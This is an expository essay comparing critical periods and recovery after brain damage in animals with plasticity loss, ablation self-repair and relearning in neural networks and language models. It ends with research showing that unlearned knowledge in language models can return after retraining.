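Critical periods end as the brain develops brakes on plasticity. One of these is inhibition, but some inhibition is also necessary for a critical period to begin. In mice that can't make enough GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, closing one eye doesn't cause the usual shift. Diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect, restores the shift. As the inhibitory circuits mature further, they help to end the period.

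Structural changes also limit plasticity. The brain prunes many synapses, which leaves fewer alternatives to strengthen later. A mesh of proteins and sugars, called a perineuronal net, also forms around many inhibitory neurons and stabilizes their connections. When researchers dissolved these nets in the visual cortex of adult rats, closing one eye shifted the neurons' responses again. The adult cortex had evidently kept some capacity for this change, which the nets had been suppressing.

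### The Kennard principle

In the 1930s, Margaret Kennard damaged the motor cortex of monkeys at different ages and found that the youngest had the mildest movement problems afterward. Later writers turned this into the Kennard principle, which holds that the brain tolerates damage better the earlier it happens. Kennard was more cautious, since some of her young monkeys developed new problems as they grew.

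*Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* allows a cleaner comparison than most studies of patients, because the animals had no brain disease before surgery. Surgeons removed the left hemisphere from eight infant monkeys, typically about nine weeks old, and from two adults. The surgery affected the limbs and the visual field on the opposite side, as it does in patients.

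| Test | Surgery in infancy | Surgery in adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Turning toward food 15° into the affected half of the view | 53% of trials | Never |
| Dragging the weak hand | 90% of arm movements | 90% of arm movements |
| Dragging the weak foot | Under 10% of leg movements | 16% of leg movements |
| Crossing a horizontal bar | Hung below it and usually fell, for the first two years | Walked along it upright |

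Early surgery preserved some vision but did not help the hand, and the adults were better at crossing the bar. The adults had presumably learned this long before the operation, whereas the infants had to learn it with one hemisphere. Two adults are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests a general weakness in the principle, which is that early damage can interfere with skills the brain has not yet acquired.

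The earliest damage can be the most harmful. Rats that lose frontal cortex in their first few days of life end up more impaired than rats that lose it as adults, yet rats operated on at about ten days old recover well. Bryan Kolb, who ran many of these experiments, relates the difference to brain development, since neurons are still moving into place in the first days but are rapidly forming synapses at ten days.

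Vicki Anderson and colleagues reported in 2009 that children who had brain injuries before age two had problems across many mental abilities, while children injured later scored closer to normal. The causes of brain injury vary with age, so age may not explain the whole difference.

Crowding can impair other skills even when language recovers. Karen Lidzba and colleagues found in 2006 that, among people with early damage to the left hemisphere, those who relied more on the right hemisphere for language did worse on visuospatial tests. Newport's tests of emotional voices showed, though, that not every right-hemisphere skill suffers.

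### Blurred images early in training

Artificial networks have no perineuronal nets and no inhibitory circuits that mature with age. If they still have critical periods, some of the effect in animals may come from learning itself. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in a convolutional network, a type designed for images, that learned to sort small photographs into ten categories.

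The researchers imitated a cataract by shrinking each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again, which removed the fine detail. They trained the network on blurred images for some number of epochs, or passes through the training images, and then on sharp images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error rate was much higher, up to three times the normal rate.

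To find the most sensitive stage, they also blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest around epoch 30, when the network would normally be improving fast. The same blur late in training had little or no effect.

The kind of disruption also mattered. Turning the images upside down early in training caused no lasting deficit. Replacing them with random noise caused a lasting deficit, but a milder one than blurring them did. The researchers argue that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blur that images contain no fine detail. They compare training on noise to raising animals in the dark, which can prolong the critical period.

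Achille and colleagues also tracked how strongly the network's output depended on its weights, using a quantity called Fisher information:

tr(F) = E[‖∇w log p(y|x)‖²]

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, and ∇w is the gradient, which measures how that probability's logarithm responds to small changes in the weights. E is an average over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell while accuracy kept improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in much the same way.

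In normal training, the network relied mainly on its middle layers. Long training on blurred images made it rely more on higher layers, and it continued to do so after the images became sharp. This shift may have caused the lasting deficit, but the measurements don't prove it.

The network is only partly comparable to a kitten. A kitten's open eye competes with the closed one for the same neurons, while this network had a single stream of images. The researchers also say that no amount of further training can overcome the deficit, but 160 epochs are not enough to establish that.

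### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity when nothing is wrong with its early training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of tasks, each to distinguish two categories of photographs, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

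The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler program with no intermediate layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 percent. The networks failed at new learning, which differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge while learning something new.

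In related experiments, many units became almost inactive and the weights kept growing. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, prevented much of the loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation, which repeatedly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least-used units, worked best overall. Artificial networks therefore don't inevitably lose plasticity.

### Plasticity in language models

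The networks in those experiments were small by current standards. Large language models are pretrained on huge amounts of text before any fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the other on 3 trillion. The version with more training was better before fine-tuning, but afterward it scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions and about 2 percent lower on several standard tests. Models with seven billion parameters showed no such loss up to 3 trillion tokens.

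The longer Springer's models had trained, the more they forgot after a given change to their weights, even if the change was random noise. This may be a different failure from the one in Dohare's networks. It also differs from what happens in cats, whose visual cortex resists change in adulthood.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured new learning more directly. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals, they tested how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. Experience with other languages helped the larger models at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. They estimated the onset as:

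T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. A model twice as large can train on about 77 percent more tokens before the decline begins. The formula predicts that the decline will begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with seven billion, but both figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages can't be the only cause.

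A trained model can lose plasticity and still do better than a new one. *FIRE* (2026) reports that longer pretraining made language models worse at learning from later text, but that resetting all their weights didn't improve results. The reset also erased what the models had already learned, which was more useful than the plasticity it restored.

Developers can also preserve plasticity during pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, values above the usual 0.1 led to better results after fine-tuning. For one model trained on a large amount of text, 0.1 gave the best predictions after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning.

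### Does the order of training matter?

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of pretraining and mostly on English for the second. Models with 100 million to a billion parameters ended up worse at predicting English than models that had started with English. In small image networks, a similar disadvantage nearly disappeared as the networks grew. Replacing 30 percent of the language models' training steps with English from the start reduced their disadvantage.

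Harwani and Zheng conclude that early data can use up capacity that later data needs. But the models that started with English also had much more English practice in total. The researchers say each half of training was long enough for learning to level off, which makes the extra practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The order of training data also mattered in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), where abstract data improved question answering most when it came before ordinary text and gave no average benefit afterward.

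Speech models give conflicting results. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) looked for two effects known from people: a second language is harder to learn later, and a first language lasts better with longer exposure. They found no clear evidence of either in how well models distinguished speech sounds. Models that started the second language later tended to do better in it.

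Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found a lasting effect of early experience. They imitated international adoption by abruptly switching the language on which they trained speech recognition models. After about 4,000 training steps in French, a model first trained on German recognized German hardly better than it would have without the audio. Yet it later relearned German to a set level in 14 percent fewer steps than a model never trained on German. This advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the model's earliest layers with those of a model trained only on French. Korean-born adoptees raised in Europe also relearn Korean speech sounds unusually fast.

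### What a developer can change

A brain's critical period depends partly on biology, including the maturing of inhibition and the growth of structures that limit plasticity, although experience can alter its timing. A network's critical period depends on the state of its weights after training so far and on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

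Developers often lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which makes later changes smaller. This can't fully explain critical periods in networks, because Achille and colleagues still found a critical period when they kept the rate constant. Plantinga and colleagues also avoided lowering the rate late in training. They conclude that learning alone can produce such effects, but they don't conclude that biology is unimportant in people.

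A developer can raise the learning rate again, reset inactive units or return to weights saved earlier in training. But Springer and colleagues found that a higher learning rate also made models forget more of what they had learned in pretraining.

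## What compensates when part of a language model is switched off

If researchers ablate part of a language model and leave the other weights unchanged, the model can't compensate by learning. If it still gives the right answer, parts that were already there must be producing it. Researchers can record how each remaining component responds to the same sentence before and after the ablation, which nobody can do in a brain.

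### How to measure compensation

Large language models are usually transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token of text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. A layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

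Since the components add their outputs together, researchers can calculate how much one head contributes directly to the score of the correct token. They then ablate the head and see how far the score really falls:

Share restored = (D − H) / D

When part of a language model is ablated, or switched off, the rest of the network can compensate without any retraining. This is called self-repair. Suppose an attention head directly contributes 2.0 units to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. Later parts of the model have made up the other 1.4 units, or 70 percent of the head's direct contribution.

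The formula works best for heads that act directly on the answer. A head that mainly prepares information for later layers may contribute almost nothing directly, yet removing it can still badly hurt the model's performance. The result also depends on the ablation method. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on unrelated text. The head may never normally output zero, so zeroing it can disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the head's function.

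### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the first well-documented case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", and measured the gap between its scores for the two names.

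Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, did most of the copying of the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the gap shrank by only 5 percent. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a somewhat larger loss in the same model, where the original gap of 2.57 fell by 0.28, or 11 percent. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing components one at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both groups.

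Gong and colleagues also checked whether the backups respond to damage in general. They ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after an ablation. After they ablated the name movers, the eight known backups ranked near the top. After they ablated other sets of three heads that harmed the model about as much, the ranking identified the backups no better than chance, so the backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

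Wang's team suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score at the middle layers.

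Both experiments used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models as they processed ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the loss on average, but rarely in full. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model made up almost nothing, and sometimes it did better without the head.

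Some of this compensation happens without another component taking over. Ablating a head tends to make the numbers in the list smaller overall, so the final rescaling step amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this restores around 30 percent of the head's direct contribution.

### Backups or released opposition?

Rushing and Nanda describe another mechanism that would produce the same numbers without a "backup" that starts working when the main part fails. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 units and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, leaving a net benefit of 0.6. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.6 and the formula again gives 70 percent.

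This kind of opposition is common. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, with nothing ablated, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. This can't explain the original backup heads, because they were found in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern.

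An ordinary ablation can't easily separate the two mechanisms, because it only compares the model with and without a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the component's signal gradually instead. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then turned these neurons' signal down from full strength to zero, and on to its opposite.

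A spare part that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. A component that opposes the signal should change steadily:

E = a + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the correct answer. λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. The constant a is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. A negative γ means the component opposes the signal.

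Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already present.

Their evidence counts strongly against an abrupt switch but, as they acknowledge, less strongly against a gentle curve. They also selected components that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportion that opposed the signal may not be typical.

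The formula may reconcile the two accounts. If a is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, a head contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup even though its response to the signal never changed. This would fit Ahmad and colleagues' finding that seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task followed such a line, all with a negative γ.

Other evidence also suggests that the backup heads have a function in the intact model. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads copy names in other kinds of text. Their compensation is closer to using latent capacity than to acquiring a new function.

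The reason models can compensate is less clear, since developers don't train them to survive ablation. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the running total is like a draft answer, and each layer reduces the error left in it. If an early head fails, a later head can correct the error. They found that the backup heads began copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive, which supports this idea. But some basic types of head don't seem to have replacements, so this can't be how every part of a model works.

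### Less compensation in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models compensated less well than smaller ones, even though they have more heads that could take over. The researchers gave the name task to six models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve names to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's averages.

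| Parameters | Contribution removed | Drop in the gap between names | Share restored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative drop means that the model favored the correct name more strongly after the ablation than before.

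Much of the difference comes from how much suppression the ablation could release. Heads that act as suppressors normally reduced the gap by about 1.1 units in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 in the largest. When the researchers prevented the largest model's most responsive heads from changing their output, the drop grew from 0.58 to 0.88, so the model still had useful backups. But the response was spread over 34 heads, compared with one in the model with a billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may have canceled some of the benefit.

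The researchers saw a similar pattern when they stored the retrieval heads' weights at low precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. In the smallest model, about 55 percent of the removed contribution showed up as a loss at the output, compared with 91 percent in the largest. A test on a small model could therefore make a deletion look safer than it would be in a large one.

Size can't be the only factor, though, since the seven-billion-parameter model in the Hydra experiments restored about 70 percent on a different task. Gupta's results come from one type of sentence, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Even partial compensation can keep the answer right. The 12-billion-parameter model started with a gap of about 4.3, so a drop of 0.58 would usually leave the correct name well ahead.

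### Deleting experts

Some language models contain larger parts that developers can delete. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers include a set of parallel subnetworks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and activates only a few of them. The layer then combines their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the token's input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is that expert's gate weight, which sets how much its output counts. In a common design, the gate weights of the chosen experts add up to 1.

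Suppose the router chooses two experts for each token and scores expert A at 0.45, B at 0.30 and C at 0.10. A and B run, with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If a developer deletes A, the router chooses B and C, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The layer's output then depends partly on an expert that training had fitted to other tokens. If the developer instead set A's output to zero but left A on the router's list, the router would still choose A, and C would not run.

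Developers delete experts mainly to save memory, because a model has to keep all of them loaded even though it uses only a few at a time. REAP, the pruning method introduced in *REAP the Experts* (2025), removes the experts that seem least important on a sample of text. In *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), Rasymas and Kvedaras tested it on five tasks from a web-hosting company, including writing marketing emails in several languages. A model with 30 billion parameters kept 93.6 percent of its quality on the writing tasks after losing a quarter of its experts.

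A rival method, which merges the least important experts into others, kept only 62.5 percent. A plausible reason is that merging alters the remaining experts, whereas pruning does not. The two versions of the model scored within a point of each other on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed most of this damage.

The high score for pruning shows that a model can work without its least important experts, but deleting the wrong ones can severely damage it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts on which the whole model depends. After the researchers deleted them, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produced repetitive text and lost their ability to reason. Deleting three other experts from a single layer only raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.70 to 8.71.

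When experts are deleted, a router can send their tokens to other experts, but these collapses show that the remaining experts may not be able to perform the same function. The number of experts deleted therefore predicts the damage poorly.

The super experts were largely the same ones whether the text was English, Chinese, mathematics or computer code. They seem to do something the model needs for any text, although the name "expert" suggests a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. Deleting an expert removes a single capability cleanly only if training has concentrated that capability in it, and some researchers now train experts with this in mind.

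### Switching off language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues identified language-selective neurons in language models with a localizer, a test modeled on brain scans that compare responses to language with responses to a control task. They then ablated these neurons and argued from the results that the neurons form a "language network".

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes this inference. AlKhamissi's team set the neurons' outputs to zero, which can damage a model whatever the neurons normally do. The damage could be especially great if the selected neurons had unusually large outputs. To show that a group of neurons is specific to language, researchers also need to show that ablating it spares other abilities.

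*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with 46 tasks and six models. For each task, the researchers found the most important 0.1 percent of neurons. They ablated these neurons by replacing their outputs with their values on a different input, then tested the model on all the other tasks. Ablating the neurons for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent, but on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5 percent. Setting the outputs to zero instead gave similar results.

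This answers much of the objection, because switching off neurons that the model needs for everything should have lowered the other scores too. It doesn't directly show that AlKhamissi's selection of neurons was sound, because the newer study chose its neurons differently.

Ablating such neurons still leaves much of the ability intact. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers ablated the 1 percent of units that responded most to each point of grammar they tested, then asked the model to judge which sentences were grammatical. Performance fell by 7.61 percent on average, compared with 1.68 percent when they ablated random units.

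If a language model can still do a task after some of its units are switched off, the remaining units may have shared the work all along, or they may have compensated for the loss. Test scores can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to measure how the remaining units' contributions changed after the ablation, as they do for attention heads.

### Help from outside the weights

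Information in the prompt can also compensate for a missing component. Suppose an ablation leaves a model unable to recall that Honus Wagner played baseball. If a user pastes his biography into the prompt, the model can probably still say which sport he played, because it then needs only the components that find and copy information from the prompt, as the name movers do.

Tools can compensate for abilities that a language model has lost. A calculator can make up for poor arithmetic, and a search engine can supply missing facts. The model can also pass a question to a second model that still has the ability and return the second model's answer.

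When a model regains a lost ability by using a document or tool, stroke researchers would call this compensation rather than true recovery, because the model loses the ability again once the document or tool is unavailable. The distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know what the weights contain, but less to a developer who wants to stop a system from doing something, since the system as a whole can still do it. A developer who tests the model only without documents or tools could therefore conclude that a capability is gone when it would return in ordinary use.

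Outside help only works if the model can still use it. A single sentence can supply a missing fact, but a skill such as grammar is much harder to supply, because a model without it may not understand the instructions. Damage to the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt would also make a pasted document less useful, even if it contained the right answer.

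## How a trained network regains a capability that was removed

Self-repair happens while a model's weights stay fixed, but further training can also restore a lost capability. Such training is common, since companies routinely fine-tune models for new purposes and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. When a capability returns during training, the network may have learned it again from the new examples, as a new network would, or the weights may have held most of it all along and training only made it usable again. A developer who wants a capability gone needs to distinguish these cases, because knowledge still in the weights can return even if nobody trains the model on it again.

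### Items that recover without practice

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1986 that retraining a damaged network on some of the items it had once learned also improved its performance on the others. Hinton and Plaut (1987) explained why in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. Their network had 10 input units, 10 output units and 100 hidden units between them. They trained it on 100 pairs of random patterns until it gave the right output for every input. They then trained it on five new pairs alone, which changed the weights and impaired its recall of the original 100.

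When Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 improved almost as much at first. The same happened when they retrained only 10 pairs and measured the other 90. Since the patterns were random, the practiced pairs contained no information about the rest, so that information must have survived in the weights. Each connection in this network also had a second, fast-changing weight for temporary memories, but Hinton and Plaut say their analysis applies equally well without it.

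### An example with two weights

The effect already appears in a network with a single output unit and two weights, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned the right outputs for two items, A = (1, 0.5) and B = (0.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity:

cos θ = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1² + 0.5²) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

Damage now shifts the two weights by g₁ and g₂. The output for A is wrong by g₁ + 0.5g₂, and the output for B by 0.5g₁ + g₂. Retraining on A alone moves the weights only along the direction of A's input, and stops when A's error reaches zero. Because B's input points partly the same way, B's error changes too:

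new error on B = old error on B − 0.8 × old error on A

If the damage is random and equally likely in every direction, retraining on A removes an average of 64 percent (0.8²) of the squared error on B. The share removed depends on the particular damage, as three cases show.

| Shift in the weights | Error on A before | Error on B before | Error on B after retraining on A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
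| (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

In the last case, the damage makes the output too high for A and too low for B. Correcting A lowers both outputs, so B gets worse. With these two items, complete retraining on A makes B worse after about 31 percent of random shifts. Retraining on A still helps B on average because similar inputs usually go wrong in the same direction.

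A small amount of retraining on A would harm B in only about 20 percent of cases. Hinton and Plaut also show that the benefit to unpracticed items fades as retraining continues.

Random patterns are less alike than A and B. For patterns of zeros and ones, Hinton and Plaut calculated an average squared cosine of 0.25, so one practiced item helps another only modestly. But the help adds up. If a network without hidden units retrains on 50 of 100 items, an unpracticed item should at first improve about 94 percent as much as a practiced one:

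(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

The top line is the gain an unpracticed item gets from training on the 50 practiced items. The bottom line is the gain a practiced item gets from training on itself and the other 49.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) gives much the same explanation. The network spreads each association over all its weights, so retraining on a few associations pushes all the weights back toward their old values.

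Improvement on unpracticed items doesn't always mean that a network had kept them, because practice can also help with items the network never learned. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* calls this generalization, and reserves the word recovery for improvement that depends on the original learning. A test for hidden knowledge therefore has to rule out generalization. In networks with hidden units, the paper found recovery without any generalization. Recovery varied with how far the weights moved back toward their old values.

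### Where the damage is

Hinton and Plaut disturbed the weights but left every connection in place. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) removed connections, which is closer to what a stroke does. The network had learned to turn the spellings of 40 short words into simplified meanings. One group of connections, near the input, did the first stage of processing the spelling, and another, near the output, corrected a rough first guess at the meaning.

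Plaut deleted enough connections near either the input or the output that the network got only about 20 percent of words right, then retrained it on half the words. After damage near the output, accuracy on the retrained words passed 90 percent within 20 passes through the list, and accuracy on the words left out of retraining rose from 20 to 68 percent. After damage near the input, the retrained words took more than 40 passes to reach 90 percent, and the other words didn't improve.

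Plaut attributes the difference to what each group of connections does. Words with similar meanings need similar corrections, so practice on "cat" also repairs what the network needs for "dog". For connections near the input, the repairs for different words have little in common, because words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "cot", can have unrelated meanings.

This may help explain why therapy helps some patients more broadly than others. Plaut describes EE, a postal worker who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a head injury. EE studied 12 of 24 words containing "-ough", using cards with pictures as memory aids. EE's score rose from 4 to 12 on the studied words and from 1 to 7 on the other 12. In a later experiment with 54 words, EE's score rose from 44 to 100 percent on the studied half and from 44 to 85 percent on the other half. EE's reading had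 been stable before treatment, so natural recovery is unlikely to explain the gains.

Other patients improve only on the words they practice. Their damage may lie closer to where the brain processes spelling, on Plaut's account. This idea is testable but hard to confirm, because nobody can inspect a patient's connections as Plaut inspected the network's.

In another simulation, with 100 artificial words, retraining the network on words with unusual meanings for their category improved its performance on untrained words more than retraining on typical words did. Retraining on typical words even worsened its performance on the untrained unusual words. Plaut (1996) later extended this work in a journal article.

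### Pruning place names from a language model

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, applied the lesion-and-retrain experiment to language models. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero.

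They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of names it finds. A perfect score is 1. Pruning cut F1 from 0.937 to 0.034, and two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. The recovered fraction expresses this as a share of what the model had lost:

Recovered fraction = (R − P) / (O − P)

Retraining recovered 98 percent of the score lost in the removal. The score was 0.937 originally, 0.034 after the removal, and 0.915 after retraining, so the fraction recovered is (0.915 − 0.034) / (0.937 − 0.034).

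That figure doesn't show that the knowledge had survived. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the task's own data, about 15,000 sentences with the names labeled, so they were teaching it the task again. The two epochs of retraining weren't much shorter than the original fine-tuning, which took only three. To find out whether surviving knowledge helped the pruned model relearn the task, they would have needed to compare it with a model that had never learned it.

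The pruning was also less selective than it sounds. The F1 scores cover every type of name, so a drop to 0.034 means the model had lost almost the whole task. In DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, pruning neurons at random did more damage than pruning the same number of neurons most tied to place names.

| Model and neurons pruned | F1 before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs | Recovered fraction at 2 epochs |
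|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT, tied to place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 | 98% |
| DistilGPT2, tied to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 | 141% |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 | 50% |

If the selected neurons had been the ones DistilGPT2 needed most for the task, removing them should have hurt performance more than removing random ones. The 141 percent also shows a weakness of the recovered fraction. A model that was still improving when the researchers pruned it can end up better than it started simply because it trained for longer. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same extra training.

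Lo and colleagues also found that the last layer of DistilBERT originally had the largest share of the neurons tied to place names, but a layer nearer the middle had the largest share after retraining. Neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something related before. One had originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, it responded most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were still among its top five words.

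This looks more like latent capacity than a wholly new function. But the researchers caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose. Their measure also ranks neurons only relative to one another, so some will always rank highest, as in the winner-takes-all maps of the hand.

### The held-out relearning test

Later work mostly concerns unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses particular knowledge but keeps the rest. Developers want to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous information this way because retraining a large model without the material is very expensive. Unlearning usually alters weights throughout the model instead of deleting neurons, so the altered weights may still encode the knowledge.

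Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a demanding standard for removal. Take the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948. If a model has truly lost it, its weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so they devised a held-out relearning test:

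1. Collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Retraining the model on the facts in T can't teach it the facts in V, because T contains no clues to them. If the model can answer questions about V again after this retraining, the answers must still have been in its weights.

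They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, retraining it on 628 facts for six epochs and testing it on another 157. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from various subjects, and questions on hazardous topics. The unlearning methods worked in different ways:

- Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well.
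- RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads the unwanted material and tries to preserve that activity for other text.
- A method using random incorrect answers trains the model on false versions of the facts.

Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original's to get a recovery rate. Retraining the original model too controls for other benefits of the extra training, such as practice with multiple-choice questions. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method, counting only unlearned models that kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy on other material.

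Retraining brought back much of the knowledge of dates even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 percent, leaving the model useless for other purposes. The model still hadn't lost the facts, so the methods probably didn't fail because they were too gentle.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the evidence for hidden knowledge, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60 percent after both models are retrained and the unlearned one scores 53 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent, but only 80 percent of the original model's advantage over guessing has returned. That is still far too much to conclude that the facts were removed.

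### Checking the test

The test works only if T contains no information about V. Deeb and Roger checked this with a control that Lo's experiment lacked. They invented names with random years of birth and gave a model that had never seen them the same retraining on T. It scored at most 31.2 percent on V, not far above guessing. Any large recovery on this material must therefore come from earlier learning.

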